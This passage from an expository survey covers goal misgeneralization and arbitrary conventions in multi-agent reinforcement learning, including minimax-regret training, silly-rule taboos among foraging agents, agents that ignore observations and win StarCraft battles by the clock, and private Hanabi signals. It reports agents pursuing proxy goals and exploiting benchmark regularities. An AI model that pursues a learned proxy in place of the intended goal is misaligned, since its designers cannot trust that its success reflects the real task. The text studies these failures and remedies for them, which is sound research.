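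It is less clear which goal the agent has. The blog post describes it as following the other player, while the paper describes it as imitating a demonstration. The paper's description fits better because the agent repeats the route after its partner disappears. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* uses a stricter standard, which requires internally represented goals, meaning something in the network that works like a learned measure of reward. Neurons that register a sphere or the presence of a bot are far from meeting that standard.

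The case also does not clearly meet the requirement that the agent be capable of the intended goal. Shah and colleagues count an agent as capable if a little further training would be enough for it to achieve the goal. They list the agent's abilities as getting around the environment and imitating another agent, but neither would let it find the correct order without a demonstration. Since the trained agent could not solve the task alone, its failure with the anti-expert may be partly due to a lack of skill.

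Another part of the objection is that no training episode ever penalised the agent for following. Bhoopchand and colleagues accept this and call the result unsurprising, since the agent had met only near-perfect experts. The point seems right for this agent. It learned a rule that fitted all its training episodes, and the fault lay in those episodes.

But agents can go wrong even when training contains some of the missing evidence. In an example Shah and colleagues designed, an agent earns points for apples and can pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always around, kept collecting too many shields in longer episodes after the monsters had gone, even though shields had never earned them points. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, mostly switched to apples.

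### Training situations that separate the goal from its proxy

Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training the sphere agent with a mix of partners, including noisy ones and ones with different aims, so that it learns whom to copy and when to explore alone. Shah and colleagues tested the same kind of remedy in CoinRun, a video game in which the player should collect a coin. When the coin was always at the right-hand end during training, agents learned to run to the end and typically ignored a coin placed elsewhere. Spreading the coins over the last 20 per cent of the level during training was enough to make agents go for coins anywhere in the level.

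This remedy depends on knowing what to vary. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied training methods that search for the revealing situations automatically. They call a training situation, or level, "distinguishing" if some policy that is perfect for the proxy goal earns a return on the true goal that is more than a set amount $C$ below the best possible. For the sphere agent, an episode with an anti-expert would be distinguishing.

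Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the training levels is distinguishing and returns lie between 0 and 1. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average return is within $\alpha$ of the optimum. Training never reaches the exact optimum, and if it stops within $\varepsilon$ of it, it may stop at this policy when $\alpha \le \varepsilon$. With anti-experts in 1 per cent of episodes, for example, blindly following the partner lowers the average return by at most 0.01. In a deployment where a share $\beta$ of levels is distinguishing, the same policy can lose more than $\beta C$.

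The alternative is to train for the worst case. The regret of a policy $\pi$ on a level $\theta$ is the gap between the best return anyone could get there and the return the policy gets:

$$G(\pi; \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \theta) - V(\pi; \theta).$$

In minimax-regret training, an adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is largest, and the agent tries to minimize that maximum. If the agent blindly followed its partner, the adversary would always pair it with the anti-expert. If the agent can fully observe the level, some policy has zero regret on every level. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum therefore has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any level, however common the distinguishing levels are after deployment.

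Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this with a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze, varying the share of levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. In one maze, the cheese was usually in the top left corner, and a mouse with the wrong goal would run to the corner. Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels produced such mice until about 10 per cent of levels had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods worked at 1 per cent, and some at lower shares. In another maze, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and ordinary training needed only about 1 per cent of levels to have the cheese and dish apart.

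The strongest method altered levels as well as selecting them, and used the exact best score for each level. It produced the right goal in all three mazes at every share above zero. But designers seldom know that score and must estimate it from the agent's best score so far. In the remaining maze, where the mouse collects keys to open chests, the method did worse with this estimate than ordinary training did. The distinguishing levels had few chests, so the mouse rarely scored high by chance, and the adversary underestimated how much better the mouse could have done.

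The mouse had no partner, and the sphere task would be harder. Its order is hidden, so even an ideal agent without a reliable guide must lose some points finding it. The guarantee then allows for the smallest worst-case regret that any single policy can achieve. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) showed that learning can stall in such cases, because the adversary keeps choosing levels where regret cannot fall and neglects others where the agent could still improve. The paper proposed a refinement that keeps learning going.

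The adversary also needs access to bad partners. When no training level distinguished the right goal from the wrong one, the mouse learned the right goal only if the adversary could edit levels to create ones that did. If every available bot is an expert and the adversary can change only the terrain, it cannot create an episode in which following a bot loses points.

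## A taboo on a harmless berry

The bot in the sphere world affected the agent only by showing it a route. When agents can also punish each other, they can create a reason to avoid a harmless object. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), based largely at DeepMind, deliberately set up such a case in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. Their agents learned to avoid a harmless berry because other agents punished them for eating it. For part of training, groups with this taboo did better than groups without it.

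The researchers call the taboo a "silly rule", a term from *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018), by Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield. A silly rule has no direct effect on anyone's material welfare, although people may take it very seriously. For example, men among the Awá of Brazil put only dark feathers on their arrows, and the group mocked the one man who used bright ones.

### The foraging world

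Twelve agents, each with its own network, train together, and eight of them, chosen at random, play in each 1,000-step episode. They move around a small grid with enough berries, in 24 colours, that they don't have to compete for them. Each berry is worth 4 points. Pink berries are poisonous, and starting 100 steps after an agent eats one, the berries it eats are worth only 1 point each. The agent can't see that it is poisoned, and poisonous berries differ from the rest only in colour.

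This is a very hard credit assignment problem. By the time the poison takes effect, the agent has eaten many other berries. Its discount factor is 0.99, so a loss 100 steps away is weighted at only about 37 per cent. The agents also learn from segments of 100 steps, so the pink berry and the start of its effect hardly ever fall in the same segment. Skipping one pink berry gains an agent little if it eats another soon afterwards.

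Agents can also fire a punishing beam at each other. Firing takes 20 points from the agent that fires and 35 from its target. Eating a berry that the experimenters have made taboo marks an agent, which then appears in a different colour to every agent except itself. An agent that hits a marked agent receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15, and the mark disappears.

| Who is hit | Effect on user | Effect on target | Effect on group |
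|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| Marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |

If a share $p$ of potential targets is marked, an agent that fires indiscriminately gains $15p - 20(1-p)$ per hit on average, which is positive only when $p$ is above 4/7, or about 57 per cent. Agents therefore generally have to learn to recognise the mark to profit from the beam. They also have to be quick, since 15 points is slightly less than the value of four healthy berries. Even a justified hit leaves the group with 20 fewer points, so punishment helps the group only if it prevents enough poisoning.

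Köster and colleagues compared three conditions: no taboos, a taboo on the poisonous berry, and taboos on both that berry and a harmless one. Each population stayed in one condition, with 15 populations in each of the two taboo conditions. In an early version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), the researchers remarked that one might expect the simpler set of rules, without silly ones, to be easier to learn.

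### Punishing first, avoiding later

The agents began by acting at random. They first learned to stop hitting unmarked agents. In the taboo conditions, hits on marked agents then increased as the agents got better at punishing. Later, both these hits and the number of taboo berries eaten declined.

Agents learn to punish first because punishing earns reward as soon as there are marked agents to hit, and agents that eat berries at random are often marked. Avoiding a harmless taboo berry increases reward only once others punish reliably. If eating the berry leads to a hit with probability $c$, the berry is worth $4 - 35c$ points on average. Eating it still brings a net gain while the other agents are bad at punishing and $c$ is below about 11 per cent, but it brings an average loss of 24 points when they catch four violators out of five.

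The berry's colour has come to predict a loss because the other agents have learned to punish, although the berry itself has not changed. The red and green light came to predict reward in much the same way, because a partner responded to it. Here, however, the experimenters rewarded the agents for responding.

The taboo on the pink berry works the same way, but it also protects the agents from poison. A skilled punisher delivers a large loss much sooner than the poison does, so agents can more easily identify the berry as the source. The time agents spent poisoned fell quickly over training with either set of taboos, but did not fall without them.

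At first, agents with two taboos ate more taboo berries than agents with one, because there were twice as many to eat, and they punished each other more. Later in training, they ate fewer taboo berries in total than agents with one taboo.

Köster and colleagues explain this by a difference between learning to punish and learning to avoid. Agents spot a mark, chase its owner and aim the beam in the same way whichever berry caused the mark, so practice at enforcing one taboo carries over to the other. But they have to learn to avoid each berry separately. The harmless taboo berry gives agents more violators to practise on, and better punishers make it easier for everyone to learn to leave the pink berry alone.

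### A temporary gain for the group

After the initial learning, groups in both taboo conditions had a higher collective return (the sum of all agents' rewards) than groups without taboos, even after subtracting the reward lost through punishment. To test whether the silly rule increased the return, the researchers divided training into ten periods and compared the two taboo conditions in each. Groups with the silly rule had a significantly higher return in three of the ten periods.

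| Period of training | $t(28)$ | $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 3.94 | 0.0005 |
| Fifth | 3.26 | 0.003 |
| Sixth | 2.43 | 0.022 |

Making ten comparisons raises the probability that at least one difference will appear significant by chance, so the researchers applied a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the threshold for $p$ from 0.05 to 0.005. The differences in the fourth and fifth periods remain significant at this threshold, but the one in the sixth doesn't. The gain in the fourth period was large, about 1.4 times the standard deviation among populations, but by the end of training there was no longer a significant gain.

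A 2021 manuscript of the study, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, suggests that the gain may fade because maintaining a useless norm lowers the agents' reward, or because agents avoid poison in imprecise ways, such as moving more slowly in general. Groups with one taboo also eventually become good at punishing, which gives them a chance to catch up.

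Within each condition, populations that got more practice at punishing in the first fifth of training tended to spend less time poisoned in the second fifth. The correlation was strong with one taboo ($r = -0.79$, $p = 0.0004$) but weaker and not significant with two ($r = -0.39$, $p = 0.15$). The populations with two taboos all punished a lot early on, which may have left too little variation for a clear correlation.

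These correlations are weak evidence that practice was the cause, because a population that happened to learn everything quickly would both punish and avoid poison early. The comparison between conditions is stronger evidence, since the experimenters decided which populations got the second taboo. It shows that the second taboo helped, but mechanisms other than practice could have contributed.

### One agent and one berry

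In a busy world, an agent may leave a berry uneaten because it is chasing another agent or because it has learned to avoid the berry. To tell these causes apart, Köster and colleagues ran probe tests. They took each agent's network from 20 points in training, switched off learning, and put the agent in a small empty room with either a single berry or a single marked agent in front of it. They then measured how long the agent took to eat the berry or fire at the marked agent, up to a limit of 30 steps, and repeated each test 20 times.

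Agents learned to avoid the pink berry in both taboo conditions, but not when trained without taboos. Agents trained with the silly rule as a second taboo also avoided the harmless taboo berry. They avoided the pink berry more than agents with one taboo did, and were faster to punish the marked agent. As before, early punishing in the probes was associated with later avoidance of the pink berry, and the correlation was clear with one taboo ($r = -0.86$, $p < 0.0001$) but uncertain with two ($r = -0.46$, $p = 0.085$).

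The probe shows that the berry's colour was enough to trigger avoidance. Nobody in the room could have punished the agent, so refusing the harmless berry lost it food without sparing it any punishment. The same caution made sense in training, because a mark lasts until another agent punishes it. An agent that ate a taboo berry while alone could still be punished when it next met another agent.

The agents might also keep avoiding the berry long after the others had stopped punishing agents for eating it. An agent that never eats the berry cannot discover that it has become safe, just as the boat race agents that always chose purple partners learned little about teal ones. The experiment does not show how long the avoidance would last, because the taboos never changed during training.

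### When a pointless rule pays

Each agent benefits from avoiding the harmless berry only because the others punish those who eat it. The group gains nothing from the avoidance itself, but it benefits when agents break the silly rule early in training, because this gives them practice in punishing each other. Once everybody obeys the rule, it provides no more practice.

The claim that a silly rule is useful therefore depends on the setup. The agents also had an important rule to learn, and they enforced both rules with the same beam, so practice with one could carry over to the other. They gave up little by obeying the silly rule, since it put only one of 24 plentiful colours off limits. The experiment did not test whether the same amount of extra practice in another form, such as marking some agents at random, would help as much. It might have, in which case the benefit would come from practice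 in general and a designer would have no particular reason to include a pointless taboo.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already found, in a simpler model, that whether silly rules help a group depends on how much reward punishers give up by signalling. Their agents did not have to learn how to punish, only to judge from their interactions whether enough of their group were punishers to make staying worthwhile. Silly rules added interactions in which agents could learn about each other without risk. But punishers gave up a small amount of reward $c$ in every interaction to signal that they would punish.

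If a share $d$ of interactions concerns silly rules, there are $1/(1-d)$ interactions for every important one, or 20 when $d = 0.95$. A punisher loses $c$ points to signalling in each interaction, so at $c = 0.02$ it loses 0.4 points for every important one. An important interaction brings its victim 1 point if the bystander is a punisher and −1 if not. An agent is the victim half the time, so if 80 per cent of the group are punishers, it gains 0.3 points on average, which is less than the 0.4 lost to signalling. In the simulations at this value of $c$, groups with many silly rules collapsed rapidly, while those with the fewest kept their members. When $c was low enough, groups with many silly rules survived false alarms about enforcement better. They also broke up sooner when punishers really had become too rare, which is an advantage in this model because members of such a group are better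 off leaving.

### Norms that the agents create

The main limit of the berry experiment is that the experimenters decided which berries were taboo and programmed the marks and the reward for hitting a marked agent. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown how the rules, or the willingness to punish, would arise.

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) took up part of this question in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. They left it to the agents to settle what the group disapproves of. Whenever one agent has another within range of its beam, everyone later learns what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval and holding fire as approval. From these records, each agent trains a classifier $\Psi$, a separate network that estimates whether the group would punish what the agent is looking at. The agent then receives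 an extra internal reward:

$$\Omega = \begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if it fires and } \Psi \ge 0.5 \\ -\beta & \text{if it fires and } \Psi < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if it does not fire.} \end{cases}$$

The agents thus have a built-in motive to punish whatever the group punishes, but nobody tells them what that is.

A weak initial pattern is enough to start a norm. The training procedure gives equal total weight to occasions when agents fired and occasions when they didn't, however rare firing is. A well-trained classifier therefore outputs a value above 0.5 wherever firing is more common than average. Suppose agents fire on 2 per cent of all occasions but on 3 per cent of occasions when the target is grey. The classifier then labels grey as disapproved, and every agent earns a bonus for firing at grey targets, which makes the difference grow. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect.

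The agents played a game in which 16 players can replant berry patches in red, green or blue. Half the players get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other half favour green in the same way. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is, so a field of one colour produces about three times as many berries as an even mix. Planting takes time that a player could spend eating, so each player has an incentive to leave it to others. Each player displays the colour it last planted, and tends to turn grey after eating.

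If we ignore the costs of planting and punishing and assume the players share the berries evenly, the three kinds of field compare as follows.

| Field | Berries (even mix = 1) | Average points per berry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| All blue | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| All red or all green | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Over 20 runs, groups with the classifier moved closer to a single colour than ordinary learners did and earned more in total. They fired the beam about as often as ordinary learners, so the improvement must have come from using it differently. But some runs settled on blue, which is no player's favourite. If players happen to plant blue early and punish those who don't plant, the classifiers learn to approve of blue, and the group keeps planting it. Switching from blue to red would double the reward of half the players without reducing the others' reward once the new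 field had grown. But a player that starts replanting alone risks punishment and barely changes the field.

The blue norm is arbitrary and wasteful, but by this estimate it is worth more than twice as much as having no agreement. This example supports the usefulness of arbitrary associations better than the harmless berry does, because here the agents need a shared rule and the choice of colour matters less. It also shows that a useful norm can still be worse than an available alternative for half the group and no better for the rest.

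The researchers had to stop the classifiers from learning after an early stage of training. When the classifiers kept learning in a second game, about clearing pollution, the group's return rose sharply and then fell. One possible reason is that once punishment has eliminated a behaviour, the classifier gets no more examples of it and stops predicting the group's disapproval. Freezing the classifier prevents this, but it also locks in each agent's idea of what the group disapproves of, whether the norm is good or bad. The agents' freedom to create norms was also limited because the classifier relies on a visible cue, and the designers had chosen to display what each player last planted.

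An agent that joins an established group has a different task, which is to discover a norm that already exists. Silly rules are useful for testing this because an agent cannot know them in advance. *Reading the Room* (2026) uses 48 invented norms, so a language model can comply only by learning from the community. In *NormGym* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues put language models into simulated places such as a café, where scripted agents followed one of 50 arbitrary norms and a red cross appeared on anyone who broke it. After 200 steps, the model had to complete tasks in new episodes without any violations.

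Of seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the best managed this in 55.3 per cent of episodes. The models sometimes corrected themselves after sanctions for their own actions, but they learned little from seeing others break or follow the norm. The berry agents had the same limitation by design, since each learned only from the rewards and punishments it received.

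## Teams that coordinate without using what they observe

Agents that train together can develop habits that fit each other so well that they hardly need to see anything, whereas the agents in the previous cases relied on something visible, such as a partner's colour or path. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, suspect that such habits are common. They argue that standard methods often succeed through simple conventions, although in theory an agent with a partial view should use its history to work out the hidden state of its environment and predict its teammates. The evidence in their position paper is one small game built for the purpose and checks on three benchmarks.

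### The Prediction Game

Tessera and colleagues designed a game so that agents would have to model each other to succeed. Four agents are arranged in a ring. At each step, an agent sees the last actions of its two neighbours, chooses an action and guesses what each of the other three is choosing at that moment. All four share a reward for correct guesses.

The researchers trained networks with and without memory, along with "blind" versions of both. A blind agent receives no observations, not even a record of its own past actions, and reward can affect it only by changing its weights during training. After training, they replaced two of the four agents with bots that follow fixed cycles of actions.

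| Agents | Score with training partners | Score with two partners replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, can see | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| No memory, can see | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Memory, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| No memory, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The blind agents did nearly as well as the others in their original teams. A blind agent without memory is in the same situation at every step, so its best strategy is to always take the same action and make the same guesses, which works if its partners do the same. This habit can develop from a slight chance preference for one action, as the response to the red and green light did. With four possible actions, a team with settled habits always guesses correctly, compared with a quarter of the time for random guessing.

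The agents that could see had the information to notice that a neighbour was behaving differently, but after the replacement they did no better than the blind ones. A rough calculation suggests that they carried on as before. If the score counts each of the remaining learners' guesses separately, a learner that keeps to its habits will still be right about its old partner and will be right about each cycling bot a quarter of the time. It therefore gets 1.5 guesses out of 3 right, or half its original score. The actual scores were 42 to 51 per cent of the originals.

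### Measuring reliance on observation

Tessera and colleagues also measured how strongly the agents' actions depended on what they saw. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For an observation $O$ and an action $A$ it is

$$I(O;A) = \sum_{o,a} p(o,a)\,\log_2 \frac{p(o,a)}{p(o)\,p(a)},$$

where $p(o,a)$ is the probability that the two occur together. It is zero when they are independent. The same formula with the network's memory state $H$ in place of $O$ gives $I(H;A)$.

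Suppose an agent sees its partner go left or right equally often, and copies the partner nine times in ten. The two matching combinations of actions each have probability 0.45, and the two mismatched ones each have probability 0.05. If the actions were independent, all four would have probability 0.25. The mutual information between the two agents' actions is therefore $0.9 \log_2 1.8 + 0.1 \log_2 0.2$, or about 0.53 bits.

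| What the agent does | What the partner does | $I(O;A)$ in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Always copies the partner | Left or right equally often | 1 |
| Copies nine times in ten | Left or right equally often | 0.53 |
| Always goes left | Left or right equally often | 0 |
| Always copies the partner | Always goes left | 0 |

In the Prediction Game, an agent outputs its own action and three guesses. Each has four options, so there are 256 possible combinations, which matches the maximum of 8 bits that Tessera and colleagues give. Both measures were low for the teams that had trained together.

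A low value is hard to interpret, as the last row of the table shows. An agent that would respond to a change in its partner still scores zero if the partner never changes. The replacement test helps rule this out, because the bots did change and the agents gained nothing from seeing them.

### Partners that cannot join a convention

In the next experiment, Tessera and colleagues trained two learners from scratch alongside two of the bots. A bot might repeat each action three times, as in 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0. Each bot starts every episode at a random point in its cycle, so a learner can't memorise the sequence in advance.

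Against this bot, an agent that always makes the same guess is right a quarter of the time. An agent that sees the bot but has no memory can guess that the bot will repeat its last action, and is right two times in three. An agent with memory can also count the repetitions and predict the switch.

The results followed this order. Networks with memory learned to predict the bots, networks without memory did worse, and blind agents failed. Both mutual-information measures were much higher than before. Some of that increase would be expected from any agent that pays attention, because the bots' actions now vary, but sighted agents earned more reward than blind ones, which shows that observation had become useful. The networks had learned a grounded policy, one that depends on relevant observations instead of a prior agreement with partners.

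### Task design and architecture

Tessera and colleagues conclude that the task was at fault in the original game, not the networks. The experiment partly supports this. It shows that the networks were able to use their observations, since the same kind of network ignored them in one setting and used them in the other. In the original game they had little incentive to, because a convention earned almost the full reward. Any method that only maximises reward with the training partners could have settled on that convention.

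Architecture still matters. Among agents that could see, those with memory did better against the bots than those without. A learner with different built-in preferences might also have found a grounded policy in the original game, where both kinds of solution were available. Researchers working on the card game Hanabi have tried to discourage conventions by changing the training method instead of the task.

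The experiment also does not show that the grounded agents would cope with unfamiliar partners. They had trained with the cycling bots, whereas the agents in the replacement test had never encountered one. The paper reports no test with partners that follow another kind of rule. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence about unfamiliar partners in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*. They trained an agent with memory in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup, with partners that differed in how fast they did each job. The agent could choose which job its partner did.

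This agent did better with partners it had not met in training than did an agent without memory or one that had trained with a single partner. The researchers could also use a linear classifier to read the partner's speeds from the agent's memory state. This worked much less well for an agent that had trained with the same variety of partners but could not assign their jobs. Like the Prediction Game, this suggests that agents learn about their partners when they can earn more reward by doing so.

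Ignoring observations can also be the right policy. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives the example of two rescuers who must each choose one of two doors. Each has a private signal that is correct 80 per cent of the time. They score 10 if both choose the victim's door, −10 if both choose the other, and lose $c$ points if they split up. If they follow their signals, both are right with probability 0.64, both are wrong with probability 0.04 and they split with probability 0.32, so their expected score is

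$$0.64 \times 10 - 0.04 \times 10 - 0.32\,c = 6 - 0.32\,c.$$

If the agents ignore the signals and always choose the same door, their expected score is 0. If they follow the signals, it is 5.36 when the penalty for failing to coordinate is $c = 2$, but −0.4 when $c = 20$. The two policies break even at $c = 18.75$. The signals are equally accurate in each case, so a team that ignores its observations may have learned the task correctly, and one has to know the penalty before calling its behaviour a fault.

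### Winning at StarCraft by the clock

Benchmark designers can also accidentally make observation unnecessary. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a set of 14 battles from the video game StarCraft II, in which each agent controls one unit against the game's built-in opponent. Researchers widely used it to test cooperation under partial observability. In *SMACv2* (2022), Ellis, Cook and colleagues trained agents that received only the time step and their own identity number, so they could not see allies, enemies or their own position.

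On several maps, these agents won as often as agents with full observations. On others, they did clearly worse but still won often. With the two learning algorithms tested, the agents failed to learn a good policy on only four maps. One of these maps requires six units to hold a narrow passage against 24 attackers.

Every SMAC battle on a given map began with the same units in the same positions. If a battle also unfolds without randomness, the team's actions so far determine everything an agent will see. The team can then learn the best sequence of actions in training and replay it using only the time step. SMAC battles are not entirely predictable, but on many maps they were predictable enough for this to work. Ellis and colleagues also tried to reconstruct a trained team's estimates of future reward from the time step alone. For most of a battle, their error was only 5 to 10 per cent of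 the average estimate.

Here the time step is an incidental feature that predicts what to do because the environment repeats itself. In the Prediction Game, the regularity came from the agents' adaptation to each other, so the remedies differ. SMACv2 randomizes the units and starting positions, which stopped agents from learning to win by relying on the time step. The Prediction Game has no such starting arrangement to vary, and agents used what they observed only when their partners did not adapt.

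Ellis and colleagues also wanted agents to need information from each other. They argue that hidden information matters for teamwork only if one agent can see it, it affects what another should do, and the other can't infer it. In an optional harder version of SMACv2, the first agent to spot an enemy is sure to see it when it comes into range, but its teammates may not.

### Checks on other benchmarks

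Tessera and colleagues looked for similar weaknesses in three benchmarks. In the two-player version of Hanabi, where players see their partner's cards but not their own, agents did use their observations, but those with memory scored no better than those without. In MABrax, several agents each control part of a simulated robot's body. Agents without memory did better than those with it, probably because the current joint angles and speeds are enough to determine the next movement. In some versions of MABrax, even agents that observed nothing, not even the time step, made progress.

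Memory did help on SMAX, a faster reimplementation of SMAC, with maps in the style of SMACv2. The mutual information between observation and action was about 22 per cent of its theoretical maximum in SMAX, against 69 per cent in Hanabi. Tessera and colleagues take this as a sign that SMAX could require more of its agents. However, agents can reach the maximum only if they use all ten actions equally often. An agent that spends most of a battle shooting will fall well below it, even if its actions depend entirely on what it observes.

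There seems to be no published rebuttal of the position paper. The most direct follow-up, *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, is by the same group (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026). They examined 37 scenarios and added a second learning algorithm, which uses information from the whole team during training. They also refined the measures. The new memory measure, $I(H;A \mid O)$, captures only the information about the action that memory adds to the current observation, and they divide it by the uncertainty about the action that remains once the observation is known.

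| Benchmark | Memory raises the score | A teammate's information helps predict an agent's actions |
|---|---|---|
| MPE (simple moving particles) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, original SMAC maps | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MABrax | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Overcooked | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Overcooked V2 | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Memory brought a statistically significant gain in 16 of the 37 scenarios. In the five original Overcooked kitchens, agents can observe everything, so memory would not be expected to help. Excluding those five, memory helped in half of the scenarios (16 of 32).

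Agents may gain nothing from memory even when a task has a use for it. In the 2026 paper, Tessera and colleagues attribute the Hanabi result to their algorithms' failure to exploit memory, a more cautious reading than the 2025 paper's claim that agents can solve the game without any notion of history. A benefit from memory also doesn't prove that agents are reasoning about what they can't see. Memory helped on all nine of the original SMAC maps, but a network with memory can count time steps, and Ellis and colleagues had shown that a clock was enough on many of those maps. The simulators differ, so this explanation would need its own test.

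The test applied to the information measures was also lenient. The researchers counted a dependence as real if it exceeded the average value found after shuffling the agents' actions within each episode, which pure noise would do about half the time. A scenario counted if any of up to four training set-ups passed. The finding that agents in all 37 scenarios showed some dependence on history is therefore weak evidence, but the comparison of scores with and without memory used a proper significance test.

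Planning research shows a similar pattern in some older test problems. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) found that simple reactive policies suffice in two large problems, Cooperative Box Pushing and Mars Rovers, while the much smaller Dec-Tiger is harder because agents need memory. The number of states and actions is therefore a poor guide to whether a benchmark tests reasoning about hidden information.

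Some designers of new benchmarks have taken up these criticisms. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026), a benchmark for battles between teams, cites the success of agents that ignored their observations on SMAC as one of the gaps it aims to close. *MASBench* (2026) tests teams of language models. Its reasoning task splits the evidence for each answer between two agents so that neither has enough to answer alone. A communication convention could still help the pair, but it could not replace the missing evidence.

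## Private conventions in the card game Hanabi

Agents that pay attention to each other can still develop signals that only their training partners understand. Researchers have studied this mostly in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players depend on each other's hints. Tessera and colleagues found that agents trained on the game do use what they observe, but an agent may interpret a hint based on its partner's habits as well as the rules.

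The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The players together build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5, and score a point for each card they add, so a perfect score is 25. Players can see their partner's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. Each hint uses one of eight shared tokens, and each discard restores one. The team loses one of three shared lives when a player plays a card that doesn't fit its stack, and under strict scoring a team that loses all three gets 0.

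Because hints are scarce, a team does better if its hints convey more than their literal content. Two agents that train together can give a hint any additional meaning. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of an agent that hints "blue" to make its partner play the first card from the left, although nothing in the rules connects blue with that card. Such a convention can develop from a chance habit, as the response to the red and green light did.

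### Self-play and cross-play

Researchers expose such codes by swapping partners. In self-play, an agent plays with the partner it trained with, or with a copy of itself. In cross-play, it plays with one from a separate training run. Suppose there are $S$ separately trained pairs, and let $J(\pi_i, \pi_j)$ be the average score when the first player comes from pair $i$ and the second from pair $j$. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, describe the usual measure of reliance on private conventions, which is the difference between the two averages:

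$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_i J(\pi_i, \pi_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} J(\pi_i, \pi_j).$$

As Fukushima and Puphal recount in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026), the Hanabi challenge that Bard and colleagues published in 2020 showed that policies that scored well with their training partners failed with partners trained separately. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) proposed a training method to prevent this failure. Zero-shot coordination means playing well with an unfamiliar partner from the first game, without agreeing on signals beforehand.

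### Ten levers

Hu and colleagues explain the problem using a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating. The players earn a reward only if they pull the same lever. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9.

A pair that trains together will settle on one of the nine levers worth 1 point and earn that point every time. Another pair will probably settle on a different one. If we match players from two such pairs, they agree one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. If both had learned to pull the tenth lever, they would have earned 0.9. Ordinary self-play never leads to this choice, because partners who train together can earn more by coordinating on one of the other nine.

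The nine levers differ only in their labels, so swapping the labels leaves the game unchanged. Such a relabelling is called a symmetry. In Hanabi, the symmetries are the ways of permuting the five colours, of which *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) counts $5! = 120$. Other-Play trains an agent to do well with a partner whose labels have been shuffled. If $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries, and $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' policies, it looks for

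$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\, J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big).$$

The training program randomly relabels the colours for each agent at the start of every game. A red card might look green to one agent and yellow to the other. If the first agent hints "green", the second receives "yellow", but the hint still points to the same cards, so its literal content gets through. Private codes that depend on a particular colour fail because a hint of "blue" reaches the partner as "blue" only one time in five. The agents then learn from the score in the usual way, and such codes no longer raise it.

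The same calculation works for the levers. If both players pull the tenth lever with probability $x$ and the program shuffles the other nine, their expected reward is

$$0.9x^2 + \frac{(1-x)^2}{9}.$$

This reward is 0.11 when $x = 0$ and reaches its maximum of 0.9 when $x = 1$. But it rises with $x$ only when $x$ is above about 11 per cent, and a learner that starts by pulling all ten levers equally often has $x$ at 10 per cent, just below that. Hu and colleagues' agents did find the tenth lever, but an objective with the right maximum doesn't guarantee that every learner will reach it.

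Other-Play also requires the designers of both agents to adopt the same method, though experiments by Wolski and colleagues suggest that they need not write identical code. The researchers built 22 versions of Other-Play that differed in details such as the network type and learning-rate schedule, and kept the 11 that played competently. In Yokai, another cooperative game, pairs of agents from different versions scored 4.85 on average, compared with 4.89 for pairs of separately trained agents from the same version. The test covered only one game and one underlying learning algorithm.

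The designers must also know the symmetries. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out that finding them is computationally hard in general. They instead train agents in levels, with each level learning to play with lower ones. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) presents a way to learn a broader set of symmetries, including equivalences beyond relabelling.

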